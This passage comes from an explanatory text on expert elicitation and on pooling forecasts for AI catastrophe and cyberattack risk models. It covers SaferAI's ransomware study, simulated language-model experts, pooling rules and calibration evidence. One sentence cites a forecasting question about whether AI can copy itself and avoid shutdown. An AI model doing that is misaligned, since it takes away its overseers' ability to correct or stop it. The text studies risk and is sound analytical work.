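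Hemming and colleagues can reasonably defend their rescaling. They did it mainly so that participants could compare ranges during the discussion, and in their experience fitting a curve instead made little difference to how the charts looked. They also used a target of 80%, which requires less stretching and would give 0.7% to 30% here. Participants saw their rescaled limits and could change them in the second round.

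A risk model needs more care than a chart, so an analyst can skip the rescaling and fit the curve directly to the 60% statement, as in the last row of the table. The analyst can then present the ends of the 90% range as extrapolations for the expert to accept or correct.

### Nine cybersecurity experts

The fullest attempt to use these methods on AI risk comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In December 2025 it published the results of an IDEA study alongside its nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The experts worked on only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

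SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. It asked them to estimate how each quantity in the model would change as AI improved. The questions defined improvement using tasks from two standard tests of AI hacking ability. Experts considered a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve a given task and anything easier, but would usually fail at anything harder. They then estimated, for example, the chance that attackers with full access to that system would succeed at a certain step.

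With ten quantities and five levels of ability, each expert had to make about 50 estimates. Each estimate needed a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, a confidence level and a written reason, so each round involved about 200 numbers. Between the two rounds, forecasters with exceptional records questioned the experts' reasoning in an online workshop. The process took weeks or months. To limit the work, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

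The analysts fitted beta distributions to the probabilities and PERT distributions to the other quantities. In each run, the simulation picks one of the nine experts at random and draws every value from that person's distributions. This preserves any tendency for one expert to give high or low answers throughout, which Bates's survey simulation lost by mixing answers from different people. But the draws within a run are independent, even when the expert might be wrong about several steps for the same reason.

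SaferAI also checked whether the experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always got wider as their best guesses got further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have treated disagreement as a reason for doubt, while others were about as confident whether or not they agreed with the group.

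The score measures deference to the group, which is different from calibration, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. An expert who knows something the others don't should give a confident estimate far from the group's. SaferAI's interpretation assumes that everyone had the same information, and SaferAI acknowledges that the whole group could be far from the truth.

Other results show how hard the task was. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answers for all five levels of ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of this difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit.

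### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI could not find nearly enough expert time for 50 estimates in each of nine models. For the eight models other than ransomware, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, to simulate five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare their estimates with those of the nine human experts.

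| | Language model compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | Much smaller, sometimes by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread between experts | Narrower |
| Harder tasks | Sometimes gave attackers less help than easier tasks did |

The last result is a logical error, because the hypothetical AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The close agreement on probabilities is less impressive because the language model and the humans started from the same values without AI, and a step that already succeeds 70% of the time can rise by at most 30 points. The model of total risk also multiplies three unbounded quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per attack. If the language model's estimate of each were 70% lower than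 the humans', its total would be 97% lower even if every probability matched.

The narrow spread is a problem for anyone who uses it to represent uncertainty. One language model simulated all five experts, so they may share its blind spots, and SaferAI suspects they were too similar. A newer model might agree more closely with the nine people, but that would not show that either group was right.

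SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and its caveats about tails and independence matter for the human estimates too. The experts' ranges cover only average values, and people estimating an average are bad at allowing for rare, enormous losses, so SaferAI would prefer to model those losses separately. The simulation also omits some obvious dependence. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them, but the simulation draws the number of attackers and the chance of success with no direct link.

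### Very small probabilities

Several steps in an AI catastrophe model may have probabilities well below 1%, and an expert who answers in whole percentages can't give a value between 0% and 1%, even though 1% is ten times 0.1%. Roulette charts have the same problem if their columns are too wide. With columns five percentage points wide, an expert who thinks a probability is between 0.01% and 1% must put every chip in the first one. Columns that each cover a factor of ten would let that expert distinguish between values in that range.

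Several formats make small differences easier to see:

| Percentage | Out of 10,000 cases | Odds against | As likely as a fair coin landing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 313 | 31 to 1 | 5 times in a row |
| 0.78% | 78 | 127 to 1 | 7 times in a row |
| 0.098% | 10 | 1,023 to 1 | 10 times in a row |
| 0.012% | 1 | 8,191 to 1 | 13 times in a row |

Frequencies suit dangers that recur. Hemming and colleagues recommend using them wherever possible because experts are less likely to misread them. The unit also matters. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If 10,000 aircraft were always in the air, the limit would be one failure every 11 years. Few people can picture a billion hours, but an engineer can compare one failure every 11 years with the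 accident record. For a one-off catastrophe, though, the 10,000 cases have to be imaginary worlds, and the expert may struggle to say what varies between them.

Odds work better when the expert knows only the order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others that sorts likelihoods into coarse bands of odds instead of asking for exact probabilities. This avoids false precision, but the range widens when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If two steps each fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000.

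The facilitator can ask the expert to compare the event with one of known probability instead of asking for a number. In one method that Falconer and colleagues describe, the facilitator shows the expert a wheel with a coloured sector and asks whether the event is more or less likely than the wheel stopping on that sector. The facilitator then adjusts the sector's size until the expert can't choose. Wheels don't work for tiny probabilities, because a 0.1% sector would be about a third of a degree wide, but the facilitator can use runs of coin tosses instead. The first comparison might be ten heads in a row. If the expert thinks the event is less likely than that, the next could be 13 heads, and then 11 or 12.

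Bets can serve the same purpose. If an expert offered either side of a bet chooses to win $99 if an event happens and lose $1 if it doesn't, they must think the event has a probability of at least 1%. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so for catastrophes it is better to ask experts which event is more likely than which bet they prefer. Falconer and colleagues also warn that a long series of bets tires people out, and suggest using a few to check answers obtained in other ways.

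The remaining option is to break a tiny probability into larger ones, as a catastrophe model already does. Murray and colleagues found that narrow questions are easier to answer, but they force the modeller to specify particular routes to disaster and so miss others that an expert answering a broad question might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different routes when they answer the narrow questions, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent scenario.

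Asking an expert for both the overall probability of a disaster and the probability of each step leading to it can reveal inconsistent answers. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, but gives its three steps probabilities of 20%, 30% and 10%, which multiply to 0.6%. The facilitator can show the expert both figures and ask which of the four answers they would change.

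## Combining experts who disagree

After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, eleven people sceptical about AI risk gave a median probability of 0.12% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven people concerned about it gave a median of 20%. The arithmetic mean of these medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Pooling means combining several people's probabilities or distributions into one. Here, the choice of pooling rule changes the estimated risk by a factor of about six.

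### Two camps that barely moved

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the discussion to find out why thoughtful people disagree so strongly about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, as they explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In an earlier forecasting tournament, every sceptic had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-term questions, and two were domain experts. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected all of them to put the chance above 10%.

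The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

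| Group | Mean at the start | Median at the start | Mean at the end | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 28.4% | 25% | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two ranges still didn't overlap at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the growing political response to AI, not the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, because each group could summarise the other's case. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

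Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%.

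People who share a concern about AI can also disagree widely. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees published their probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and some respondents thought that disempowerment might not be a disaster. Few people who consider the risk negligible would attend such a summit, so the median depends on who attended as well as on the evidence.

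### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean is 26%. The odds are 1/49 and 1, so the geometric mean of odds is √(1/49 × 1) = 1/7, which corresponds to a probability of 12.5%.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves gives 10% for the catastrophe and 70% for its absence, which add up to 80% instead of 100%. Dividing both by 80% fixes this and again gives 12.5% for the catastrophe.

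If expert i has weight wᵢ and the weights sum to 1, the two rules are:

Arithmetic: p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Geometric: logit(p) = Σ wᵢ logit(pᵢ)

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) connects linear pooling and logarithmic pooling to two ways of scoring forecasts. Suppose one expert says 2%, another says 50%, and a forecaster plans to repeat one of their answers at random. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Answering 26%, the linear pool, instead reduces the expected penalty by 0.058 whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other answer guarantees as large a reduction. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and the answer that guarantees the largest reduction is 12.5%,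 the logarithmic pool.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident mistakes differently. If the event happens, the Brier score penalises forecasts of 1% and 0.01% almost equally, while the logarithmic score penalises the 0.01% forecast twice as much. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has some reason to prefer the geometric rule.

### What each rule preserves

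Arithmetic pooling gives the same total however the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose the first expert splits the 2% into 1% for an accident and 1% for misuse, and the second splits the 50% into 49% and 1%. The arithmetic means are 25% for an accident and 1% for misuse, which still add up to 26%. Geometric pooling over accident, misuse and no catastrophe gives a total risk of 10.3%, compared with 12.5% without the split, so an analyst who uses it could lower the estimate just by dividing the outcomes more finely.

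Geometric pooling has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. If the experts agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, the result is the same whether they update on it before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled probability afterward. Suppose two experts see a warning sign and agree that it is seven times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first expert moves from 2% to 12.5%, and the second from 50% to 87.5%. The geometric rule gives 50% whether the analyst pools these new probabilities or pools the old ones and then multiplies the odds by seven. The arithmetic rule gives 50% by the first method and 71% by the second.

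Arithmetic pooling gives the same answer before or after updating on evidence, as long as the analyst also updates the experts' weights. If two equally weighted experts put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and 50%, and a warning sign has a 70% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 10% chance otherwise, the first expert expected the sign with probability 11.2% and the second with probability 40%. When the sign appears, the second expert's weight should rise to 78% for having predicted it better. The experts' updated probabilities are 12.5% and 87.5%, and their weighted arithmetic mean is 71%, the same as if the analyst had pooled first. Geometric pooling gives the same answer in either order only if the analyst learns nothing from the evidence about which expert to trust.

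### Track records and decisions

The best argument for geometric pooling is its track record. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules using 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. The geometric rule also beat the arithmetic one on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.130 compared with 0.138 (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than switching rules did.

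These results may be of little use for forecasting AI catastrophe. Geometric pooling usually gives an answer further from 50%, which helps when a group's average is too cautious. Satopää and colleagues got even better results by extremising, which means raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. The best power depends on the forecasters. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, while 1.5 improved it on recent questions. For the two experts, a power of 2.5 would turn the pooled 12.5% into 0.8%, and 1.5 would turn it into 5.1%. Nobody has a record of resolved catastrophe forecasts that could be used to choose between these powers.

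Geometric pooling also responds more to extreme answers. If the first expert changed 2% to 0.02%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 26% to 25%, while the geometric estimate would fall from 12.5% to 1.4%. This sensitivity is useful if the expert has seen decisive evidence, but harmful if the expert is overconfident.

The geometric mean's sensitivity to very low estimates can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a funder can take a sure benefit of 10 or try a project that would produce a benefit of 500 if it worked. One expert gives the project a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Under the arithmetic mean, the project's expected benefit is about 25, so the funder should try it, but under the geometric mean it is only about 5. If the second expert's answer were one in a billion, the geometric mean would lead the funder to reject the project even with a benefit of 500,000. This would be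 a poor decision for a funder who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also favors the arithmetic mean for someone who is inclined to trust the experts but doesn't know which of them to believe.

No formula that uses only the experts' numbers can always be right. Suppose a dealer gives three players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately tells an analyst that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their answers is 50%. But a player holding the king would have answered 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win.

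The choice of rule should therefore depend on why the experts disagree. Geometric pooling makes most sense when they hold separate pieces of evidence that an analyst can add together. The participants in the 2023 discussion had shared their arguments for weeks and still held incompatible views of how the world works. If at most one view is roughly right, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates, each weighted by the chance that the view behind it is right. The same reasoning applies to alternative risk models and to simulated products like those Bates averaged to get 1.6%.

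Even the arithmetic mean can mislead if the analyst applies it too early. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 years if the second is, and the average of the two is 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives a 5.05% chance of failing each year and an expected lifetime of about 20 years. The analyst should calculate the result under each expert's estimate separately, then average the results.

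### Pooling whole distributions

A mixture keeps the experts' views separate. It is the arithmetic mean of their densities, so if two experts have equal weight, half the draws come from each. Suppose the first expert's distribution is Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2%, and the second's is Beta(25, 25), with a mean of 50%. The mixture has one cluster near 0 and another around 50%, with little between them.

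Some analysts average the parameters instead, which gives Beta(13, 37). This distribution has a single peak near 25%, a value that both experts consider very unlikely. Another shortcut is to fit one beta distribution to the experts' best guesses. Guesses of 2% and 50% have a mean of 26% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, which gives Beta(0.61, 1.73). This distribution represents the view of a single, very uncertain person and hides the fact that both experts were fairly confident.

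| Method | Mean | Weight between 10% and 40% | At least one event in 50 exposures sharing the same unknown probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the two distributions | 26% | 4% | 75% |
| Averaged parameters, Beta(13, 37) | 26% | 98% | More than 99.9% |
| One curve fitted to both best guesses, Beta(0.61, 1.73) | 26% | 39% | 88% |

For a single event, all three give the same risk. For a danger that recurs, the mixture preserves the substantial chance that the first expert is right and the danger is small, while averaging the parameters removes it. Researchers can also use the mixture to decide what to investigate, because evidence that favoured one expert would change the estimate a lot.

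Averaging the parameters of two beta distributions is a form of logarithmic pooling. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues define this pooling as raising each expert's density to the power of that expert's weight, multiplying the results and rescaling the product so that the area under it is 1. With two betas and equal weights, the result is the beta with the average α and average β.

This rule favours narrow distributions. If the second expert were less sure and gave Beta(2, 2), still with a mean of 50%, the pooled curve would be Beta(1.5, 25.5), with a mean of 5.6%, while the mean of the mixture would stay at 26%. The rule also gives no weight to any value that either expert's distribution excludes. If one expert's range stops at 5% and the other's starts at 20%, the rule cannot produce a pooled distribution.

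### One expert per run

In a model with several steps, the analyst also has to keep each expert's answers together. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. The first expert gives them probabilities of 10% and 20%, for a risk of 2%, and the second gives them 62.5% and 80%, for a risk of 50%.

| Source of the first step | Source of the second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | First expert | 2% |
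| First expert | Second expert | 8% |
| Second expert | First expert | 12.5% |
| Second expert | Second expert | 50% |

If the simulation picks an expert separately for each step, as Bates's did, all four rows are equally likely and the mean risk is 18.1%. If it picks one expert for the whole run, only the first and last rows can occur and the mean is 26%.

Multiplying the pooled step probabilities also gives 26% if the analyst updates the weights between steps. The first step has a pooled probability of 36.25%. If it happens, the second expert's weight rises from 50% to 86%, which raises the pooled probability of the second step from 50% to 72%. Multiplying 36.25% by 72% gives about 26%. The error from mixing the experts' answers grows with the number of steps. If each expert's total risk were split into six equally likely steps, mixing their answers would give 12.4%, and only one run in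 32 would use the same expert for every step.

SaferAI picked one of its nine cybersecurity experts for each run in this way, with equal chances. An analyst who trusts some experts more can set each one's chance of selection equal to their weight. By storing the expert's name with each result, the analyst can also report each expert's results alongside the combined results. The method works less well when experts answer only the questions in their own field, because no one then supplies a full set of inputs. If the specialists fall into recognisable camps, the simulation can pick a camp for each run and draw the input for each step from a specialist in that camp. Otherwise the analyst has to choose how strongly to link the inputs for different steps, and test several values.

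### Cooke's classical model

An analyst may not want to weight experts equally if some are much better than others. Roger Cooke's classical model sets the weights using test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity, and the analyst scores each expert in two ways.

The calibration score measures how well the true values fit the stated percentiles. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The analyst compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the actual shares, sᵢ, over q questions:

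D = 2q Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of D at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get a weight of zero (*Aggregating predictions from experts*, 2019).

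Suppose two experts answer ten questions each:

| | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals, from lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| D | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The overconfident expert's narrower ranges give them twice the careful expert's information score, but calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, so calibration mostly determines each expert's weight. The pooled risk is 2.2% if the careful expert gave the catastrophe 2%, and 49.8% if the careful expert gave it 50%, so the experts' performance on ten unrelated questions in effect determines whose estimate is used.

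Luck can strongly affect the result of such a short test. Even a perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten 90% intervals has a 7% chance that at least three of them will miss the true value. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

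The calculation also treats the questions as independent. An expert who underestimates the general pace of AI progress could miss several AI questions for that one reason and look much worse than a single mistake deserves. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) develops a correction for this problem.

### Does the weighting help?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises the early evidence. Cooke's weights outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. In 27 of those studies, they outscored both equal weights and relying entirely on the best expert. But the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, and they measured success by the product of calibration and information, which the weights are also based on. Both choices favour Cooke's method.

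Cross-validation is a fairer test, because the analyst uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the pooled distributions. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this for 33 studies in 2017. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of them, so the differences in experts' performance were not just luck. However, when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights had a calibration score only about three-quarters as high as equal weights on the remaining questions. They won on the combined score because their distributions were about twice as informative. That trade-off is good for many engineering decisions but less attractive for a catastrophe model, where false precision is a major worry.

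Results from other settings also favour simple methods unless the panel contains poor experts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that plain linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage after the researchers added unreliable models.

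### Test questions for a catastrophe

Performance weights are useful only if people who do well on the test questions also do well on the real question. An analyst can check this for sea levels or equipment failures, but not for human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

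| Possible test questions | What they would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and policy over the next few years | Understanding of AI progress | The camps often agree on these while disagreeing about extinction |
| Rates of cyberattacks and AI incidents | Skill at estimating particular steps | They leave out the steps that involve losing control |
| Past accidents and failures of other technologies | Judgement about how societies handle danger | Experts may know the answers, and AI may be different |

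Near-term AI questions could produce arbitrary weights, although they are the most tempting choice. If both camps make similar forecasts for 2030, which camp gets more weight on a question about 2100 will depend on small differences in luck. The Forecasting Research Institute has questions that resolve in 2030, but it leaves open how much to trust the more accurate side about 2100 after that. Questions about incident rates are more promising for a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, because they can closely resemble the model's inputs.

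Without convincing test questions, analysts usually give each expert equal weight. Equal weights aren't neutral, because whoever chooses the panel sets the weight of each camp. The 2023 discussion had equal numbers on each side, and the mean of all 22 final forecasts was about 12%. If each camp's average forecast stayed the same, a panel with nine sceptics for every concerned member would give a mean of 2.8%, and the reverse ratio would give 21.5%. An analyst can report each camp's result alongside the pooled figure so that readers can apply their own weights.

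## How well experts' ranges and probabilities have held up

In 2018, twenty experts on ice sheets gave 90% intervals for 16 quantities that the analysts could check. If the experts had been well calibrated, about 288 of their 320 intervals would have contained the true value, but at most 192 did. A modeller might respond by widening every expert's distribution, but in a six-step model of AI catastrophe, one common way of doing this can make the estimated risk 27 times higher with no new evidence about AI.

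Catastrophe models use both ranges for measurable quantities and probabilities for events, and giving well-calibrated answers of each kind is a separate skill. Ranges are well calibrated if 90% of a person's 90% intervals contain the true value, while probabilities are well calibrated if about 70% of the events a person calls 70% likely happen.

### How often ranges contain the true value

In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) list where each true value fell in each ice-sheet expert's distribution. The true value was inside the expert's 90% interval in 173 to 192 of the 320 cases (54% to 60%), depending on whether values at the edge count as inside. The best expert's intervals contained 14 or 15 of the 16 values, and the worst expert's contained three or four.

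Experts did better in Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, which tested the four-part question the IDEA protocol uses. In two of its three studies, epidemiologists and public health experts (21 in one, 24 in the other) predicted infectious disease rates. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted numbers of marine invertebrates. Overall, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an average shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

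In two of the studies, the four-part question appeared to reduce overconfidence more than a three-part version in which the analyst sets the confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

Larger collections also show widespread overconfidence. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts would fail a calibration test that only one in 20 well-calibrated experts should fail. Nane and Cooke plotted 6,761 forecasts from almost the same group and found that the true values clustered in the lowest and highest percentiles of the experts' distributions, as they do when ranges are too narrow.

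Expertise doesn't reliably make people's ranges more likely to contain the true value. In one experiment, information technology professionals gave ranges that were centred closer to the true values than students' ranges but were also narrower, so the two groups missed about equally often.

Experts also tend to err in the same direction. On one ice-sheet question, the true value was above all 20 experts' medians and above 15 of their 95th percentiles. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell relative to the experts' estimates, and differences between experts explained 2%. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed about 5,000 90% intervals from an older collection. They suggest that much of the apparent difference between questions may be noise, because a quantity that happens to turn out unusually high will be above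 most experts' ranges even if the question was no harder than the others. Whatever the cause, agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its members are right.

Pooling experts' distributions improves calibration somewhat. On the calibration score described in the previous section, a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Nane and Cooke found that equal-weight mixtures averaged 0.31, while about three-quarters of individual experts scored below 0.05. A mixture is wide wherever the experts disagree, which offsets some of their overconfidence. Averaging the ends of their ranges loses this benefit. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and lies outside both ranges. An analyst who plans to use a mixture should therefore test it before widening each expert's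 distribution, or the correction may go too far.

### How often events happen at their stated probability

If generals give many battles a 70% chance of success, an analyst can check whether they win about 70% of them. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that this is hard in national security because important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgements are often secret.

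Even over a long record, a forecaster can get a good average score with poor calibration. Nane and Cooke imagine two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at every forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days at every forecast above 50%. The second forecaster's average Brier penalty is still lower, at 0.088 compared with 0.168, because they separate wet days from dry ones much better. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster, but a modeller who multiplies that forecaster's stated probabilities would get badly wrong answers, for example by using 35% where the actual frequency is 1%.

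Small probabilities are the hardest to check. If forecasts are well calibrated, it takes about 300 forecasts of 1% to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen, and about 3,000 forecasts of 0.1%.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't reveal who overestimates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

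Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between their questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score, which is still far more than anyone will ask about AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters' incentives are lopsided. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something with a one-in-a-million chance loses almost nothing. An unsure forecaster who cares about this score has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

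### AI forecasts that have come due

The largest set of forecasts covering both AI progress and extinction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

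Some of the tournament's near-term questions now have answers, which show that both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this question would now give the experts about 79% of the weight.

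That update is limited because forecasts about AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) tend to be wrong together. Across all the tournament's topics, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Forecasters who were more accurate in the near term didn't clearly give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so these results don't settle which group to believe about 2100.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly, partly to identify the people who forecast AI best. So far, typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, with some exceptions, such as forecasts of how much AI would help people in controlled studies. The evidence is less clear for their forecasts of AI's adoption and effects on society.

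Faster progress bears most directly on the first of Carlsmith's six steps, whether advanced systems will become possible and affordable. Carlsmith gave that step 65%, so raising it to 100% would increase the overall risk only from 5.1% to 7.9% if the other probabilities stayed the same. They might change too, since rapid progress could leave less time to make systems safe, but a benchmark result doesn't measure this effect.

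### The record of machine forecasters

Modellers have begun to use language models as estimators, so these models' forecasting record matters. On short-term questions, they now forecast almost as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

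The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test. *The copier line* is more critical of that test. Forecasters could see a market price for some questions, and 442 of the 527 scored worse than they would have by copying it. None demonstrably beat it. This makes it harder to use language models in catastrophe models, because a language model that is good at weighing a market price has no comparable starting point when it estimates whether humans will lose control of AI.

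Adding more language models doesn't reliably improve a combined forecast. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than for the team of the ten best bots. A modeller who averages many language models without checking their track records could therefore do much worse than one who uses only a few good ones.

These contests also test probabilities of events, while a risk model may need ranges for quantities such as the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that its simulated experts expressed less uncertainty than its human experts, especially about the most capable hypothetical AI. There is the least evidence about that AI, so good scores on short-term events don't justify accepting the simulated experts' narrow ranges.

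### Why nobody can score the spread for a single event

When a step can happen only once, its outcome can test only the mean of the second-order distribution. A modeller who is certain the probability is 10% and one who considers 0% and 20% equally likely both give the step a 10% chance overall, so the outcome is not evidence for one modeller over the other.

Scoring the whole distribution instead of its mean makes matters worse. Suppose a judge applies the Brier score to every possible value of p and averages the penalties, weighting each by its probability. If the distribution has mean m, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the average penalty is:

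E[(p − x)²] = (m − x)² + Var(p)

The variance, Var(p), adds to the penalty whatever the outcome, so a modeller can always improve their score by reporting only the mean, as if they were certain of the probability. For a step with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this reduces the penalty by 0.01.

Collecting outcomes from many one-off events doesn't test the spread of experts' distributions if each event has its own probability. An analyst could check whether events with a mean probability of 10% happen a tenth of the time, but this would test only the means. Testing the spread requires several outcomes that share one unknown probability, such as repeated tosses of a coin that may be loaded.

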